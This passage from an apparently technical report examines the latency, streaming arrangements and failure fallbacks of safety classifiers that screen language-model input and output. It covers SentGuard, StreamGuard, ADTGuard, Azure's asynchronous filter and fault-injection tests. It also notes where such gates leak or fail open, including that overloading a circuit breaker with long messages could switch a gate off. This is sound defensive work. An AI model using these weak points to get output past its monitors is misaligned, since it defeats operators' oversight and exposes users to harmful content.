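| One-token verdict, *Persona Guardrail* | One unnamed accelerator | Up to 4,096 tokens; 5 requests a second | 19 ms | 77 ms | The model call only |
| The same | The same | The same limit; 50 requests a second | 25 ms | 104 ms | The model call only |
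| Label for a text, *Protect* | Not stated | Length and load not stated | 65 ms | 77 ms | From submission to the end of the label |
| Label and explanation, *Protect* | Not stated | Length and load not stated | 653 ms | 1,100 ms | From submission to the end of the explanation |
| No reasoning, Islam and colleagues | One H100 | WildGuardMix prompts; load not stated | 67 ms (average) | Not given | Time per prompt |
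| ARBITER, Islam and colleagues | One H100 | WildGuardMix prompts; load not stated | 664 ms (average) | Not given | Time per prompt |

The rows cannot be ranked because almost everything differs between them. By median, Uber's language model appears about twice as fast as the embedding classifier, although it uses roughly 90 times as many parameters per token. Better hardware, prefix caching and more efficient serving software are more likely explanations than any speed advantage of large models. Times also vary widely for the same model, with Protect taking 26 or 65 milliseconds depending on the test and Uber's model taking anywhere from 19 to 95. A difference that large between two products could come entirely from how their makers ran the tests.

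The broad differences are more reliable. Searching text for patterns takes a fraction of a millisecond, and a classifier that gives a short verdict takes tens of milliseconds. Writing out reasoning or an explanation can take hundreds. The tenfold gap between ARBITER and the version without reasoning is the best evidence of how much time reasoning adds, since both ran on the same prompts and the same type of processor.

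The checks also do different jobs. A pattern search, however fast, cannot replace a classifier that interprets the request in a message. Comparing the speed of two checks makes sense only when both run on the same texts and the comparison includes their misses and false blocks.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A test that sends one request at a time leaves out the time requests spend in a queue. At an average of 53 milliseconds per request, the logistic-regression version of *Reflex-Guard* could handle about 19 requests a second if it took them one by one. At 15 requests a second, its load would be 80%, and the average wait for a verdict in the simple queue would be about 260 milliseconds, nearly five times the published figure. Batching could reduce this wait, but a test with a batch size of one doesn't measure by how much.

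Islam and colleagues report throughput of 15.02 prompts a second without reasoning and 1.51 with it. These figures are the inverses of the average times, so they don't show how either model behaves when many requests compete for the processor. If the ratio held under load, an operator would need about ten times as much hardware for the reasoning gate to handle the same traffic.

A safety check's average latency is not enough to set its timeout, because the ratio of 99th-percentile (p99) latency to the average varies too much between systems for a rule of thumb to work. The p99 was about six times the average for the logistic-regression version of *Reflex-Guard*, but only 1.15 times the average for the text labels in *Protect*.

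Measurements that leave out the network understate the latency of any gate that runs on another machine. Uber's p90 at the model is 61 milliseconds, below its limit of 100, but a constant 40 milliseconds for the network and the application would raise it to 101. An operator therefore needs to measure from when the caller sends the request to when the caller can act on the verdict.

Benchmarks can also discard requests that timed out or were too long, so that the reported p99 covers only requests that received a verdict. When 2.1% of requests get no verdict, the p99 of the rest is roughly the 97th percentile of all traffic. The p99 of all traffic is undefined, because more than 1% of requests never get a verdict. A latency figure should therefore come with the no-verdict rate from the same test.

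Programs that generate test traffic can also hide slow periods. Many wait for a reply before sending the next request, so when the gate slows down, they send fewer requests and record fewer slow ones. Engineers call this error coordinated omission.

Suppose a program is meant to send 100 requests a second for 100 seconds. The gate normally answers in five milliseconds but freezes once for two seconds, then answers everything that is waiting. If the program waits for each reply before sending the next request, it has only one request open during the freeze. It therefore records one delay of about two seconds among about 9,800 requests and reports a p99 latency of five milliseconds.

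Real users keep sending messages while somebody else's message is stuck. A program that keeps to its schedule would send 200 requests during the freeze, with delays spread evenly between zero and two seconds. Half of them, or 1% of the 10,000 requests in the test, would wait more than a second, so the p99 would be about one second. The two programs tested the same gate with the same fault, but their results differ by a factor of 200.

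To avoid this error, the program must send each request at its scheduled time, whether or not earlier replies have arrived. If it falls behind, it should measure the delay from the time the request was due. *Persona Guardrail* reports how many requests per second its test offered but not how the traffic generator handled slow replies. The processor was less than 65% busy, so any effect on the median was probably small, but the reported p99 could be too low.

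## Checking text while it is being generated

Most published latency figures are for checks on complete texts, but a chat service usually displays a reply while the model is still writing it. If the service must check the complete reply first, the user sees nothing until the model has finished writing.

An operator can shorten the wait by checking the reply in parts. The gate then has less evidence, because a harmful reply often opens with the same words as a harmless one.

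### Final, pausing and overlapping checks

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements and introduces a gate, also called SentGuard, that checks a reply chunk by chunk. A chunk ends at a comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so many chunks are only part of a sentence.

With a final check, the model writes the whole reply, the gate checks it once, and the user receives it all at once. With pausing checks, the model stops after writing each chunk and continues only after the gate has checked everything written so far and released the new chunk.

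SentGuard uses overlapping checks:

1. The model writes the first chunk into a buffer that the user cannot see.
2. The gate checks this chunk while the model writes the second one into the buffer.
3. If the gate allows the first chunk, it appears on the screen, and the gate checks the first two chunks together.
4. If the gate blocks a chunk, the model stops, and neither that chunk nor anything after it appears.

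The paper calls this arrangement asynchronous because the gate and the model work at the same time, but for the user the check is synchronous, since no chunk appears until the gate has checked it.

Let N be the number of tokens in the reply, M the number of chunks, D the time per check, and v the number of tokens the model writes per second. The time until the user has the whole reply is

- final check: N/v + D
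- pausing checks: N/v + MD
- overlapping checks: N/v + (M − 1)Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

Here Δ is how much longer a check takes than generating the next chunk, or zero if the check finishes first. The final D is for the last chunk, when the model has nothing left to generate while the check runs.

The average reply in the paper's test data has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds per check on average. The table gives the results for a model that writes 50 tokens a second and one that writes 500. The first text appears once the model has written one chunk and the gate has checked it, or, if the gate only checks at the end, once the whole reply has been written and checked. The times don't include how long the model takes to read the prompt.

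| Arrangement | First text, 50 tokens/s | Whole reply, 50 tokens/s | First text, 500 tokens/s | Whole reply, 500 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final check | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| Pausing checks | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 0.06 s | 0.90 s |
| Overlapping checks | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.06 s | 0.60 s |

At 50 tokens a second, the model needs 200 milliseconds to write a chunk, so each 36-millisecond check finishes long before the next chunk is ready. Overlapping checks then add no more delay overall than a final check, and the first text appears three seconds sooner. At 500 tokens a second, a chunk takes only 20 milliseconds to write. Fifteen checks each overrun by 16 milliseconds, which adds 240 milliseconds, and text appears only as fast as the gate can check it. The gate becomes the bottleneck above about 278 tokens a second.

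Longer chunks would solve this problem. With 20-token chunks, the fast model takes 40 milliseconds to generate each chunk, which is long enough for a 36-millisecond check. The whole reply would then take 0.36 seconds instead of 0.60, and the first text would appear only 20 milliseconds later than with 10-token chunks.

A slow model needs short chunks instead, because the user has to wait for a full chunk before the first check can start. If the model in the accounts office takes 40 milliseconds per token, a 10-token chunk delays the first words by the time needed for nine more tokens and one check. This adds up to 396 milliseconds, which exceeds the office's latency budget of 300 milliseconds. A seven-token chunk would delay them by 276 milliseconds, leaving only 24 milliseconds for the other gates.

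Yu and colleagues calculated their totals by replaying stored replies at assumed speeds of 20 to 320 tokens a second, rather than timing a running service. They report an added delay of 102.5 milliseconds at 320 tokens a second, but their formula gives 107.25. The difference is exactly one overrun of 4.75 milliseconds, so they probably counted 14 overruns instead of 15.

The formulas also assume chunks of equal length, but SentGuard's text splitter has no special rules for program code, web addresses or decimal numbers. A 100-token block of code without a comma or full stop would be a single chunk, and at 50 tokens a second the user would receive nothing for two seconds.

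Checking in chunks also increases the load on the gate. Sixteen checks take 576 milliseconds per reply, compared with 36 milliseconds for a single final check. A gate that handled one check at a time could serve fewer than two replies a second instead of almost 28. Batching would help, but the operator would still need more hardware than for a final check.

### Text that appears before its verdict

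Without the buffer, overlapping checks are asynchronous for the user as well, so a slow gate can expose unchecked text.

*Predict, Don't React* estimates this exposure from its ratio of check time to token time, written ρ. If ρ is below one, the verdict on a token arrives before the next token appears. Above one, the number of further tokens that appear before the verdict is

max(0, ⌈ρ⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up to a whole number. If a gate takes 25 milliseconds and the model writes a token every 10, the ratio is 2.5, and two more tokens appear before the gate can stop the reply. The flagged token itself is already on the screen.

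This formula applies to a single decision by a gate with no backlog. A gate that checks every token in turn at a ratio of 2.5 falls further behind as the reply goes on. If the 100th token is harmful, the model has written about 250 tokens by the time the gate returns its verdict, so the user has received about 150 tokens after the harmful one instead of two. To prevent a backlog, the gate must skip to the newest text or check less often.

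The same effect appears in SentGuard's figures if the buffer is removed. At 500 tokens a second, the verdict on the eighth of 16 chunks arrives after 308 milliseconds, when 154 of the reply's 160 tokens are already on the screen. If the harm begins in the ninth chunk or later, the user receives the entire reply before the gate can block it.

*Predict, Don't React* also measures the ratio for its own gate, StreamGuard. The tests ran on Nvidia H100 processors and averaged the time per token over 1,024 tokens, starting 1,024 tokens into a text. The smaller of two language models, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, took 9.8 milliseconds per token. The table compares this model with three sizes of StreamGuard.

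| StreamGuard's parameters | Time per decision | Ratio | Harm caught on time | Caught late | Missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.2 ms | 0.33 | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| 3 billion | 6.0 ms | 0.62 | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| 8 billion | 9.5 ms | 0.97 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

All three keep up on average, but the largest has almost no time to spare. If a check runs 4% slower than average, it takes longer than generating a token, and the paper doesn't report how often that happens. If the gate ran on another machine and the network added 10 milliseconds, one more token would appear before each verdict. The larger Llama model takes 99.2 milliseconds per token, so every version of StreamGuard easily keeps up with it. The smallest version is three times as fast as the largest and catches about as much harm on time, but it flags more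 harmless replies.

The detection figures come from 813 harmful replies in which a label marks the sentence where the harm begins. An alarm counts as on time if it comes before the end of that sentence, so the user may already have read most of the sentence. In 91% of the replies the marked sentence is the first, so the test provides little evidence about harm that begins late in a long answer. The false-alarm rates come from a separate set of harmless replies that resemble harmful ones.

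StreamGuard also raises an alarm only after two unsafe scores in a row. This rule reduces false alarms, which matter more when a gate can raise one at hundreds of points in a reply. However, it lets at least one more token through, which the exposure formula doesn't count.

### Forecasting harm

A gate can compensate for some delay by flagging a reply before the harmful words appear. Many streaming gates look for the point at which a reply has become harmful, so they would still pass a reply that contains a promise of bomb-making instructions but not yet the instructions themselves. StreamGuard instead estimates how harmful the rest of the reply is likely to be.

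To train it, the researchers cut replies off at many points and had four language models continue each fragment four times. A safety classifier then gave each of the 16 completed replies a harm score between 0 and 1. The average became the target that StreamGuard learned to predict for that fragment:

target = (score₁ + … + score₁₆)/16

For example, if 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low target, even if the original reply turned out to be harmful, because most of its continuations are harmless. StreamGuard needs the continuations only for training. In use, it reads the text so far and produces one score, so it takes only a few milliseconds.

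StreamGuard, which uses forecasting, did modestly better than Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is designed to detect the point where harm begins. The eight-billion-parameter StreamGuard caught 92.6% of the harmful replies on time and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream of the same size, on its strict setting, caught 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. Both flagged about 4.5% of the harmless replies. The comparison does not isolate the effect of forecasting, because the two gates also differ in their underlying models and training data.

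The balance between misses and false blocks depended on how the researchers combined the 16 scores. When they used the highest score instead of the average, StreamGuard caught 95.1% on time but flagged 6.8% of the harmless replies. A reasonable forecast can still lead to a false block, since the model might have gone on to refuse. The training targets also inherit any mistakes made by the classifier that scored the continuations, which was itself a version of Qwen3Guard.

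### Holding back every token

The gate in *ADTGuard* checks each token before releasing it. This is the pausing arrangement with chunks of one token, and it is practical only because each check takes very little computation. The gate uses internal states that the main model has already computed in four of its layers, rather than a separate language model that reads the text, and adds about 16 million parameters of its own. An operator therefore needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the network usually doesn't have.

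With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,024-token reply, the check delayed the first token by about 24 milliseconds and raised the time per later token from 18.8 to 21.1 milliseconds. Averaged over the whole reply, it added about 2.33 milliseconds per token, and this delay stayed almost constant for prompts of 128 to 2,048 tokens. A 36-millisecond check after every token would make the same reply take 37 seconds longer.

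The wait for the first token increases proportionally more with short prompts. With a 128-token prompt, it rose from 24.7 to 46.3 milliseconds, almost double, although few people would notice a difference that small. The tests ran one request at a time on an Nvidia A800 processor and left out the network, so the figures don't show how the gate performs on a busy server.

On a test set of 1,000 replies, ADTGuard missed 31 of 533 harmful ones (5.8%) and flagged 38 of 467 harmless ones (8.1%). Much of this balance comes from its training method. Most safety datasets label only the whole reply, so the simplest way to train a token-level gate is to mark every token of a harmful reply as harmful. A version trained this way missed only 10 harmful replies but flagged 137 harmless ones (29%), probably because it learned to treat ordinary opening words as signs of danger. ADTGuard gradually lowers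 the training targets for early tokens, using its own scores from the previous round of training.

Checking every token before release can still let harmful text through. In one example from the paper, a user asked for euphemistic insults about someone's weight. ADTGuard stopped the reply at token 105 of 236, after four of the ten insults had appeared. It had checked and allowed each of the 104 released tokens, because its risk score rose only as the insults accumulated. A faster check would not have helped, but checking the complete reply before releasing any of it could have withheld all ten insults.

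### Detection beside speed

Across five datasets, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful replies within two chunks and 97.4% within six. It flagged 7.4% of harmless replies at some point. These figures count a verdict of "uncertain" as a block. Stopping early also saved computing time, because SentGuard flagged harmful replies after an average of 5% to 27% of their text, depending on the dataset.

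Partial text is harder for classifiers built for whole replies, since they can raise a false alarm at every chunk. On the dataset that Yu and colleagues built, Llama Guard 3 flagged 59% of harmless replies at some point and Qwen3Guard's whole-reply version flagged 45%, compared with about 5% for SentGuard. That dataset favours SentGuard, which was trained on other examples made in the same way. On the other four datasets, the average false-alarm rate was 8% for SentGuard and 12% for Qwen3Guard. On one of these four, training on partial replies raised the share of harm that SentGuard caught within two chunks from 61% to 89%.

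The three papers used different measures of early detection, but their F1 scores cover three of the same datasets. In the table, a reply counts as flagged if the gate raised an alarm at any point. The SentGuard scores come from tests by ADTGuard's developers, who first trained SentGuard further on each dataset.

| | SentGuard | StreamGuard (8 billion) | ADTGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of text checked | Chunk of about 10 tokens | Token | Token |
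| Time | 36 ms per check | 9.5 ms per check | 2.3 ms added per token |
| Text held until its verdict | Yes | No, in the main arrangement | Yes |
| F1, AEGIS 2.0 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 86.8 |
| F1, BeaverTails | 86.2 | 86.6 | 87.4 |
| F1, WildGuard | 75.6 | 77.8 | 73.9 |

No gate leads on all three datasets, and the largest gap is about four points. The training data and test procedures also differed, so these scores are a poor basis for choosing between the gates. ADTGuard scored 11 points higher than SentGuard on two other datasets, but there SentGuard had to check every ten tokens instead of at the punctuation marks it was trained on. F1 also does not measure timing, so a gate that flags a harmful reply at the last word scores the same as one that flags it at the first, although by the last word the user may have read the whole reply.

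The practical differences therefore matter more to an operator than the scores. SentGuard needs only the text, so it works with a rented model, but it delays the output by a chunk. ADTGuard shows text sooner but needs access to the model's internals. StreamGuard also needs only the text, and it adds no delay if the operator accepts that some tokens will appear before their verdicts.

### Streaming modes in commercial services

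Cloud services offer a similar choice. Guardrails on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running language models, use synchronous mode by default, scanning one or more chunks of text before releasing them. AWS describes this mode as more accurate than asynchronous mode.

Microsoft's Azure service also buffers text by default and returns it in chunks. If the operator selects the "Asynchronous Filter", text goes out without buffering, and the filter's signal can lag by up to about 1,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second. A 160-token reply has about 640 characters, so all of it could be on the screen before the filter flags anything. The lag may be this long partly because some of Microsoft's optional classifiers search for known song lyrics or source code, which a ten-token chunk may be too short to reveal.

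When Microsoft (2023) announced this mode, customers had to apply for approval because users might receive harmful text that the default mode would have stopped. The documentation now lists it as available to all customers. The setting applies to a whole deployment, so an operator who wants to buffer sensitive conversations and stream the rest needs two deployments.

Developers may choose the asynchronous mode without thinking about safety. In *GPT4o Hangs after first chunk*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer investigating stalled replies switched to the asynchronous filter, a setting they had never noticed before, and reported that replies became much faster. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a popular programming kit, passes on users' advice to make the same switch. It also suggests a function that smooths the display within the application, which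 would leave the filter unchanged. These pages show that buffering can look like a fault to someone who doesn't know its purpose, but they don't show how many operators have switched.

A filter that flags text after it has appeared can stop only what follows. Yu and colleagues point out that nobody can withdraw content the user has already received. An application can delete the text from the screen when the filter flags it, but only if a developer has written code to do so. By then the user may have read or copied it, and a telephone assistant will already have spoken it aloud.

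How much this matters depends on how quickly the harm is done. If a model starts to write a long set of dangerous instructions, stopping it after two sentences may prevent most of the harm. But a colleague's salary takes only a few tokens to state, so in the accounts office even one unchecked sentence could disclose everything the gate was supposed to protect. The office should hold each chunk until its verdict arrives, even if the first words take longer to appear.

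## Testing gates with injected faults

An operator who holds each chunk of a reply until the gate returns a verdict on it must also decide what happens if no verdict comes. That decision is often a single setting, and the code behind it rarely runs in normal operation. Fault injection lets the operator run this code before a real outage triggers it.

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) examined 198 reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many computers. Of the 48 catastrophic failures, which cut off all or most users, 92% happened because the software mishandled an error it had already detected. In about a third of the 48, the mistake was trivial, such as an error handler that only wrote a log message. The gate in Gemini CLI that turns a failed request into an "allow" also mishandles a detected error.

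### A test plan for the accounts office

The tests should run on a copy of the pipeline in which the e-mail tool delivers only to a test mailbox. For each gate, the tester needs harmful items that the working gate always blocks and harmless items that it always allows. Otherwise an ordinary miss could be mistaken for a failed fallback. No other gate should block the same harmful items, because a second block would hide the fault. After a first run without faults, the tester injects one fault into one gate, sends steady traffic for a few minutes and then removes the fault.

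In the table, "fallback" means whichever setting the office has chosen for that gate.

| Fault | How to inject it | Expected result | What to look for in particular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | Delay the verdict beyond the timeout | The fallback applies at the timeout, and the late verdict changes nothing | How long users wait |
| No connection | Shut down the gate's server | The fallback applies, often well before the timeout | Time until somebody receives an alert |
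| Server error | Make the server return an error code | The fallback applies, and the log records a missing verdict | Errors that the log counts as ordinary blocks |
| Malformed verdict | Return an empty reply, half a reply or an unknown decision value | The fallback applies in every case | Bad replies that the caller reads as "allow" |
| Rate limit | Refuse requests above a set number per minute | The caller retries within its deadline or not at all, then applies the fallback | Calls sent per request |
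| Unreadable rule file | Cut the new file off halfway | The gate keeps its last valid rules and sends an alert | Items that only the new rules forbid |
| Crash after the verdict but before the log entry | Kill the gate's process between the two steps | The item goes out at most once, and the restarted gate marks the outcome as unknown | Actions that have no log entry or happen twice |

For every fault, the tester records how many harmful items passed, how many harmless items the pipeline stopped, and the detection and recovery times. Detection time runs from the injection to the moment an alert reaches a person. Recovery time runs from the removal of the fault until the gate again performs as it did in the first run. A gate set to fail open will let harmful items pass during a fault even if everything works as intended. The tester should still count these items, because the count shows how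 much harmful material the setting lets through, but should note separately whether the pipeline followed the setting.

Some faults need to be tested in several versions. A delay slightly below the timeout tests whether the caller still uses a verdict that arrives just in time. A reply that trickles in one character at a time can defeat some timeouts, because they start again whenever new data arrives. The tester should also restart the gate while the rule file is unreadable, since the running gate may hold the last valid rules only in memory.

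The plan also needs tests with two faults at once. Under the costs assumed for the accounts office, the output classifier should fail open while the input classifier is working and fail closed when it is not. Only a test that stops both classifiers can confirm that the output classifier makes this switch. If both depend on one model server, shutting down that server will stop them both.

### How many trials are enough

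Suppose a fallback fails with probability q each time the tester injects a certain fault. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the fallback fails at rate q, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is therefore about 3/n. After 600 clean trials, the fallback could still fail 0.5% of the time. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 clean trials. One failure in 600 trials raises the bound from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

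The bound applies only to requests affected by the fault. If server errors affect one request in a thousand, and the fallback fails in at most 0.5% of those cases, at most five requests in a million will have both a server error and a failed fallback. This assumes that real server errors resemble the injected ones.

Running 600 trials of each of the seven faults at each of the four gates would take 16,800 trials, or 84 minutes at 300 milliseconds each if run one after another, plus the time for restarts. But repetition is useful only where chance affects the result. If a server returns the same error code each time, the request probably follows the same path through the program, and repeating the trial adds almost nothing. Repeating the crash before the log entry is more useful, because its result may depend on a few milliseconds' difference in timing. In general, a tester learns more from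 100 trials of each of six malformed replies than from 600 trials of one, and more from varying the timing and load than from exact repeats.

### A crash between the action and the log

The last fault in the plan makes the log disagree with the actual state of the system. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that injected faults of this kind into software that installs new skills on a robot arm. The software switches the arm to the new version, measures its success rate during a trial period, and only then logs that the version has passed. A crash during the trial period can leave the new version running although the log records a failed installation. In one fault the paper describes, the program crashed when it compared timestamps that lacked a time zone with others.

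Their rule, audit-first rollback, is to restore the old version after any error and then write the log entry. The entry records a rollback if the restoration worked. If it failed, the entry records a failure and both errors, so that the operator knows to check the arm by hand. For comparison, the researchers built a "fail-open" variant that skips the restoration and just records a failure.

They injected faults at twelve points, four in each of three groups, and ran 50 trials per point with each version, for a total of 1,200 trials. The table shows how often the running version and the log agreed.

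| Injected fault | Audit-first rollback | Fail-open variant |
|---|---|---|
| Error while measuring success | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Error while restoring the old version | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Error while writing the log | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| All faults | 600 of 600 | 200 of 600 |

The gap is less impressive than it looks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the zeros follow from the definitions, because the fail-open variant omits the step that would restore agreement. Agreement also does not mean that the arm returned to the old version. In the middle row, the new version kept running under both rules, but these trials count as agreement because the log correctly recorded a failure. Audit-first rollback therefore restored the old version in 400 of its 600 trials.

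The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 99.4% to 100% for the rate of agreement, but they explain that each fault point fixes the program's path, so any correct version of the rule would produce the same counts. The 600 trials are close to twelve tests repeated 50 times, and the interval is weak evidence about a thirteenth kind of fault. The experiment is better evidence that the program follows its design at the twelve points and that restoring the old version takes little time. The median trial took 63 milliseconds with audit-first rollback and 60 without it. Both figures come from tests with a 300-millisecond trial period, compared with 30 seconds in real use.

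The tests did not include a process that the operating system kills outright. The program cannot catch the error then, so neither the restoration nor the log entry happens. Qin and colleagues suggest keeping a journal on disk for this case. An AI gate needs one even more, because nobody can roll back an e-mail. The gate can write "about to release item 4,512" before sending the e-mail and add a second entry afterwards. If it restarts and finds the first entry without the second, it can mark the outcome as unknown. This adds one disk write before each release, which counts against the latency budget.

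### Retries that prolong an overload

A caller that gets no verdict may retry the request. Retrying helps after a brief fault such as a dropped connection, but during an overload it adds requests to a server that already has too many.

In the simple queue used earlier for latency, a server that can handle 50 requests a second returns 37% of its verdicts late when 40 arrive each second. If the caller retries every late request once, the total rises to about 55 a second and the queue keeps growing. The overload can then continue even after traffic drops. At 28 new requests a second, the server would normally keep up, because retries would raise the total to only about 33. But when the queue is already long, every verdict is late and every request is sent twice, so 56 arrive each second. If the server also works through abandoned requests, it recovers only when new traffic falls below 25 requests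 a second or the callers stop retrying.

Retries also multiply along a chain of programs. If the application, a gateway and the software that calls the gate each make up to three attempts, one message can cause 27 calls.

*CONTINUITYBENCH* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes an overload sustained by retries. Both authors work for Metriqual, which makes a gateway between applications and language models. They were building a test of failover, the switch to another company's model when the first one fails. A hundred conversations lost the first model at the same time and moved to a fallback service that accepted only 15 requests a minute. The software retried each refused request after exactly two seconds, so the retries arrived together. A hundred conversations on this schedule can send up to 3,000 requests a minute, 200 times the limit. The fallback service kept refusing them, and the test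 software eventually ran out of network connections and crashed.

Pandey and Singh replaced the fixed wait with exponential backoff and jitter, which means that each wait is about twice as long as the last and includes a random part. After attempt a, counting from zero, the wait in seconds is

min(30, 2ᵃ + r)

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The first wait is one to two seconds, the second two to three, and the third four to five. The doubling reduces the number of requests, and the random part keeps them from arriving together.

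The researchers call this method necessary and sufficient to prevent the overload, but their evidence does not establish that. The account comes from development work, and the final test used a different fallback service, so the waits were not the only change. Backoff protects the service, but most of the original requests would still have gone unanswered. At 15 a minute, 100 requests need more than six minutes, while five retries with these waits end within about 36 seconds.

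A synchronous gate has even less time for retries. With a latency budget of 300 milliseconds, the office's pipeline cannot wait one second for a first retry. It may have time for one immediate retry after a dropped connection, but after a timeout or a rate-limit refusal it should apply the fallback.

With the settings in the earlier example, a circuit breaker stops all calls to the failing gate for thirty seconds after ten failures in a row. At 40 requests a second, that blocks about 1,200 calls. After the pause, many breakers send one trial call and resume normal traffic only if it succeeds.

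A breaker that counts failures in a row works well when a server is dead, but badly when it is only partly broken. If half of all calls fail at random, a run of ten failures takes 2,046 calls on average, or 51 seconds at 40 calls a second. If a fifth fail, the same run takes about 12 million calls, or three and a half days. A breaker that tracks the share of failures among the last hundred calls can react to either fault within seconds.

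The pause can also do harm. If the classifier recovers just after a pause begins, the pipeline keeps applying the fallback for almost thirty seconds, and a gate that fails open could let about 1,200 items through unchecked. Anyone who can cause enough timeouts, for example by sending very long messages, could switch off such a gate for all users. The fault tests should therefore include a partial failure and a recovery during the pause, and should confirm that the breaker sends an alert as soon as it stops the calls.

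### Backups that receive too little

A backup classifier can reduce the need for either fallback, provided it receives the information it needs. Pandey and Singh's main experiment shows how a switch to a backup can succeed technically and still fail. Each of 150 conversations had a fact in its first message and a question about that fact in its last. The researchers made the first model fail at that question with a timeout, a server error or a rate-limit refusal, and ran the set five times.

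The backup model recalled the fact in none of 750 cases when the software forwarded only the newest message, and in 744 when it forwarded the whole conversation. The zero was to be expected, because a model cannot recall a message it never received. But the backup returned well-formed replies in both conditions, so a monitor that only checks for a reply would have missed the fault. Similarly, a backup classifier that receives only the latest message may return normal verdicts while missing harm spread over a conversation. The fault tests therefore need harmful items that can be recognized only from earlier messages.

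An early version of the forwarding software worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time, but with 100 it kept the right context in only about 28% of cases, because the conversations shared one store and overwrote each other's messages. A fault test on an otherwise idle pipeline would have missed this defect.

Another approach is to start the backups before anything has failed. *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026) describes a system that sends the same task to several AI agents on different servers. It keeps adding agents until the estimated chance that at least one succeeds reaches a target, usually 90%. The estimate multiplies the agents' failure probabilities, so it is too high if they tend to fail together. A separate language model scores the quality of the answers, and the system uses these scores to choose agents for later tasks.

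In one test, Li and Du switched the evaluator from GPT-4o to the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B after the 50th task, and they report only a minor effect. This is weak evidence about AI gates, partly because HACO ranks the agents before they start and returns the answer of the highest-ranked one that succeeds. A bad score can therefore affect only later choices, whereas a gate's wrong verdict takes effect immediately. The smaller evaluator also kept replying, so the test did not cover missing scores.

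Their tests with failed networks and failed agents are more relevant to the choice of a backup. A simpler method, which usually picked the agent with the best past record, kept returning to agents that had worked well before the fault. The share of steps in which its choice failed rose by 67 to 90 percentage points across three tests after the faults began. A pipeline that chooses among classifiers by their long-term record could make the same mistake, so recent failures should count for more. HACO shifted to other servers and stayed reliable, but it had to run several agents per task. Sending every item to several classifiers would also protect against isolated failures, but it would add load to all of them during a general overload.

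### Fallbacks that depend on risk

Even with backups, some items will get no verdict. In Malomgré and Simoens's design, the fallback depends on the risk of the action rather than on the gate. If the safety check exceeds its latency budget, the design blocks high-risk actions, such as irreversible operations and the use of privileged tools, and opens a priority case for review. It may let low-risk actions pass, but must log them and refer them for review. If timeouts continue, a circuit breaker puts the system into a degraded mode.

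In the accounts office, sending an e-mail to an outsider would be high-risk and searching for an invoice low-risk. The pipeline must be able to determine an action's risk without the silent gate, for example from a fixed list of tools.

The rule for low-risk actions also depends on a working log. If one fault stops both the classifier and the log, these actions could pass without a record. A test should disable both together and check that low-risk actions stop too.

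Malomgré and Simoens built a prototype and demonstrated it in two settings. In the first, it corrected a learned scoring function that wrongly gave credit to 4,927 points on a three-dimensional grid. Twelve rounds of corrections removed all of these errors and kept the credit for the 783 points that deserved it. In the second, it checked 15 invented cases for an assistant that answers patients' messages. Two updates to the checks reduced the number of cases that needed human review from nine to none. These demonstrations are reasonable evidence that people can correct the checks without retraining the model behind them. The results don't cover checks that respond slowly or not at all, so the timeout rule is still a design proposal. Malomgré and Simoens list latency among the subjects that need further study.

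### Live probes

Tests on a copy of the pipeline cannot reveal a fault that develops later in the real one. To catch such faults, the operator can send known test items, called live probes, through the gate during normal operation. In the accounts office, a test account could ask for an invented colleague's salary once a minute. The input classifier should block each request, and any other result, including no response, should raise an alert.

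A test that sends a harmful probe must check that the block came from a real verdict, because a crashed gate that fails closed also blocks the probe. The test should also send a harmless probe to confirm that ordinary messages still get through.

With one probe a minute, a complete failure lasts about half a minute on average before a probe detects it, the same T/2 as in the formula for silent failures. Partial failures take longer to find. If a fault affects 1% of requests at random, the first affected probe comes after 100 minutes on average, and the operator needs about 300 probes, or five hours, for a 95% chance of finding the fault. If the classifier runs on ten servers and one is broken, probes sent to a random server take ten minutes on average to reach it. Sending a probe to each server every minute removes this delay. Each important topic in the rules also needs its own probe.

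Probes can raise false alarms if the classifier's verdicts vary. At one probe a minute, an item that the classifier blocks 99% of the time would cause about 14 false alarms a day. Alerting only after two failures in a row would reduce this to about one a week if the errors are independent, but the operator would learn of a real fault a minute later. An item that the classifier blocks every time is a better choice.

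A probe must also be safe if the gate lets it through. The salary should be fictitious, and any e-mail should go to a mailbox the office controls. The test account should be separate from real users' accounts, so its blocked messages don't use up anyone's rate limit or damage their trust score. The probe should enter the pipeline where users' messages enter. If the operator sent it straight to the classifier, it would keep getting the right verdict even after a configuration change had routed all real messages around the gate.

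## What products do when a check does not answer

An operator who doesn't choose a fallback gets the vendor's default. Vendors disagree about which fallback is right, and some of their defaults leave little trace when they take effect.

### Azure's content filter

Microsoft's Azure service runs prompts and replies through a content filter that fails open. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which describes no setting to change this. The table shows what an application receives when it asks for a reply in one piece.

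| What happened | Status code | Finish reason | Text | Other sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked the prompt | 400 | None | None | Error code "content_filter" |
| Filter blocked the reply | 200 | "content_filter" | Usually none | None |
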